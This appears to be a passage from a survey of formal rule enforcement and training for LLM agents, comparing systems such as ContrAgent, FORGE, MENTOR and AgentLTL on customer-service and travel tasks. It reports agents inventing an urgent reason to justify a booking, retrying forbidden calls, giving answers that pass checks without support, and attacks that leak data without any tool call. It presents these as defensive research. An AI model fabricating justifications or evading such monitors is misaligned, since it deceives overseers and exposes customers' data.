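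Sometimes what influenced an action matters more than the order of events. An email to an outside address is harmless if it summarises a public document, but not if it draws on a confidential file and someone else's untrusted text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records which earlier messages and results may have influenced each action. Its rules can block an outside email that depends on both confidential and untrusted sources. When a single agent reads everything into one conversation, any earlier result may have influenced the email, so this record adds little information beyond the order of events. It is more useful when several agents work in parallel.

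*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which uses LTL for finite runs. Its propositions can refer to a tool's arguments and results, the number of calls so far and the user's permissions. In one example, the agent needs approval before any refund and may refund at most $42, so ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even after approval.

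| System | Current state | Earlier events | Required later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | no | only through updated rules | no |
| AgentSpec | yes | only if the designer programs a check for them | no |
| FORGE | yes | yes, by possible influence | no |
| Agent-C | yes | yes, by order and result | yes |
| ContrAgent | yes | yes, by order, result and number | yes, including the very next call |

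All five can also refer to the tool's name and arguments. The refund rule is most natural to write in the last three. A shop that also wants a confirmation email after each refund has to use either Agent-C or ContrAgent.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two informal alternatives on 280 customer-service tasks, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
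|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% |
| rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| a second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The informal methods were nearly as safe, but they stopped the agent from doing many things the rules allowed, and this problem grew with the number of rules. With ten or more constraints, the agent with written instructions completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent still completed at least 77%.

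An agent told only that a call is forbidden may keep trying it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts the formulas into a game and uses it to find the calls to block and the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing. If the agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, *MENTOR* blocks the booking and suggests the distance check. On a set of banking tasks, this raised the share that the model Qwen3 completed correctly in all five attempts from 37% to 80%.

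### Run-time enforcement and training

The systems described so far check the agent's calls and leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train the model to follow the rules, but rewarding it only for the right outcome may not teach it to do so. Xiao and colleagues examined Claude 3.7's successful runs on three sets of customer-service tasks and found that 97 to 99% broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. This rule may matter little, but a reward based only on outcomes would also fail to penalize a skipped identity check.

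*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same temporal formulas for enforcement and training. Each formula has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weight of the formulas it satisfies divided by the total weight of all the formulas. This score makes up half of the training reward. The rest depends on whether the answer is correct and how closely the run resembles a reference run.

After training on 300 short procedures, Qwen3-4B answered 57% of a benchmark of 360 longer ones correctly, up from 13%. Its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. On two types of procedure that were not in the training set, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%, which suggests that it learned more than particular sequences of calls. However, the tools only did simple arithmetic, and the trained model still broke formulas that carried more than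 a fifth of the weight. The score also has the weakness of any penalty, since following other rules can offset a serious violation. If a refund procedure has ten equally weighted rules, an agent that skips the identity check and follows the other nine scores 0.9.

Elkoussy and Perez then used their formulas to block calls by seven other models. In one version, the program blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models complied less than they had without any enforcement. The formulas also require certain steps, which a stopped agent cannot take. In a shop, for example, stopping the agent could leave an order cancelled but not refunded.

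Another training method, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), converts a written policy into a program that checks each action in the agent's own runs, and the results determine which behaviour the training reinforces. When the program rejects an action, it identifies the rule it applied, so a developer can trace a bad training signal to a faulty rule. *StateAlign* (2026), which needs no rule language, ends a training run with a reward of zero if the agent attempts the requested action before obtaining the necessary information.

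As with other agents, only a run-time check can guarantee compliance. The check also keeps working when the developer changes the model. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker version of Gemini, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the share blocked through written instructions fell from 94% to 45%. A shop can combine the check with training, which reduces the number of calls the check has to reject.

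### Free text and harm outside the tool calls

Language model agents get much of their important information from ordinary text, which is hard to turn into propositions. For example, some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit confirmation. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record this confirmation, so a formula can require the call before a refund. The model still decides whether a reply like "I suppose so" counts as confirmation.

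Anand and colleagues use a separate model as the labelling function. In their travel example, the agent may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Some agents invented an urgent reason. The labelling model therefore reads the original request and records whether it gives an urgent reason, and the formula uses that record instead of the agent's claim. Small open models did this poorly until the researchers trained one for the purpose.

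Checking the agent's answers is harder still. Elkoussy and Perez test whether every name, file path and number in an answer also appears in a tool's result. An answer that an order has arrived would pass even if, according to the tool's result, that order has not arrived. A refusal with no names or numbers passes too, because there is nothing to check. In their experiment, 21% of answers passed, but a language model that read the whole run judged only 6% to be fully supported.

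Rules about tool calls also cannot prevent harm that involves no further call. An agent that has read a customer's address can reveal it in its next message. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on agents, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. The designer can sometimes prevent such harm by restricting an earlier call. If the agent cannot open an order until it has identified the owner, it has no address from that order to reveal to a stranger.

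Other harm becomes visible only over many conversations. A shop may want to limit each customer to five refunds a year, but the history that these systems check usually begins with the current conversation. The designer can have the rule read the customer's total from the shop's database instead. It is much harder to write a rule against advice that seems reasonable in the conversation but harms the customer months later, because no tool reports that harm when the agent gives the advice.
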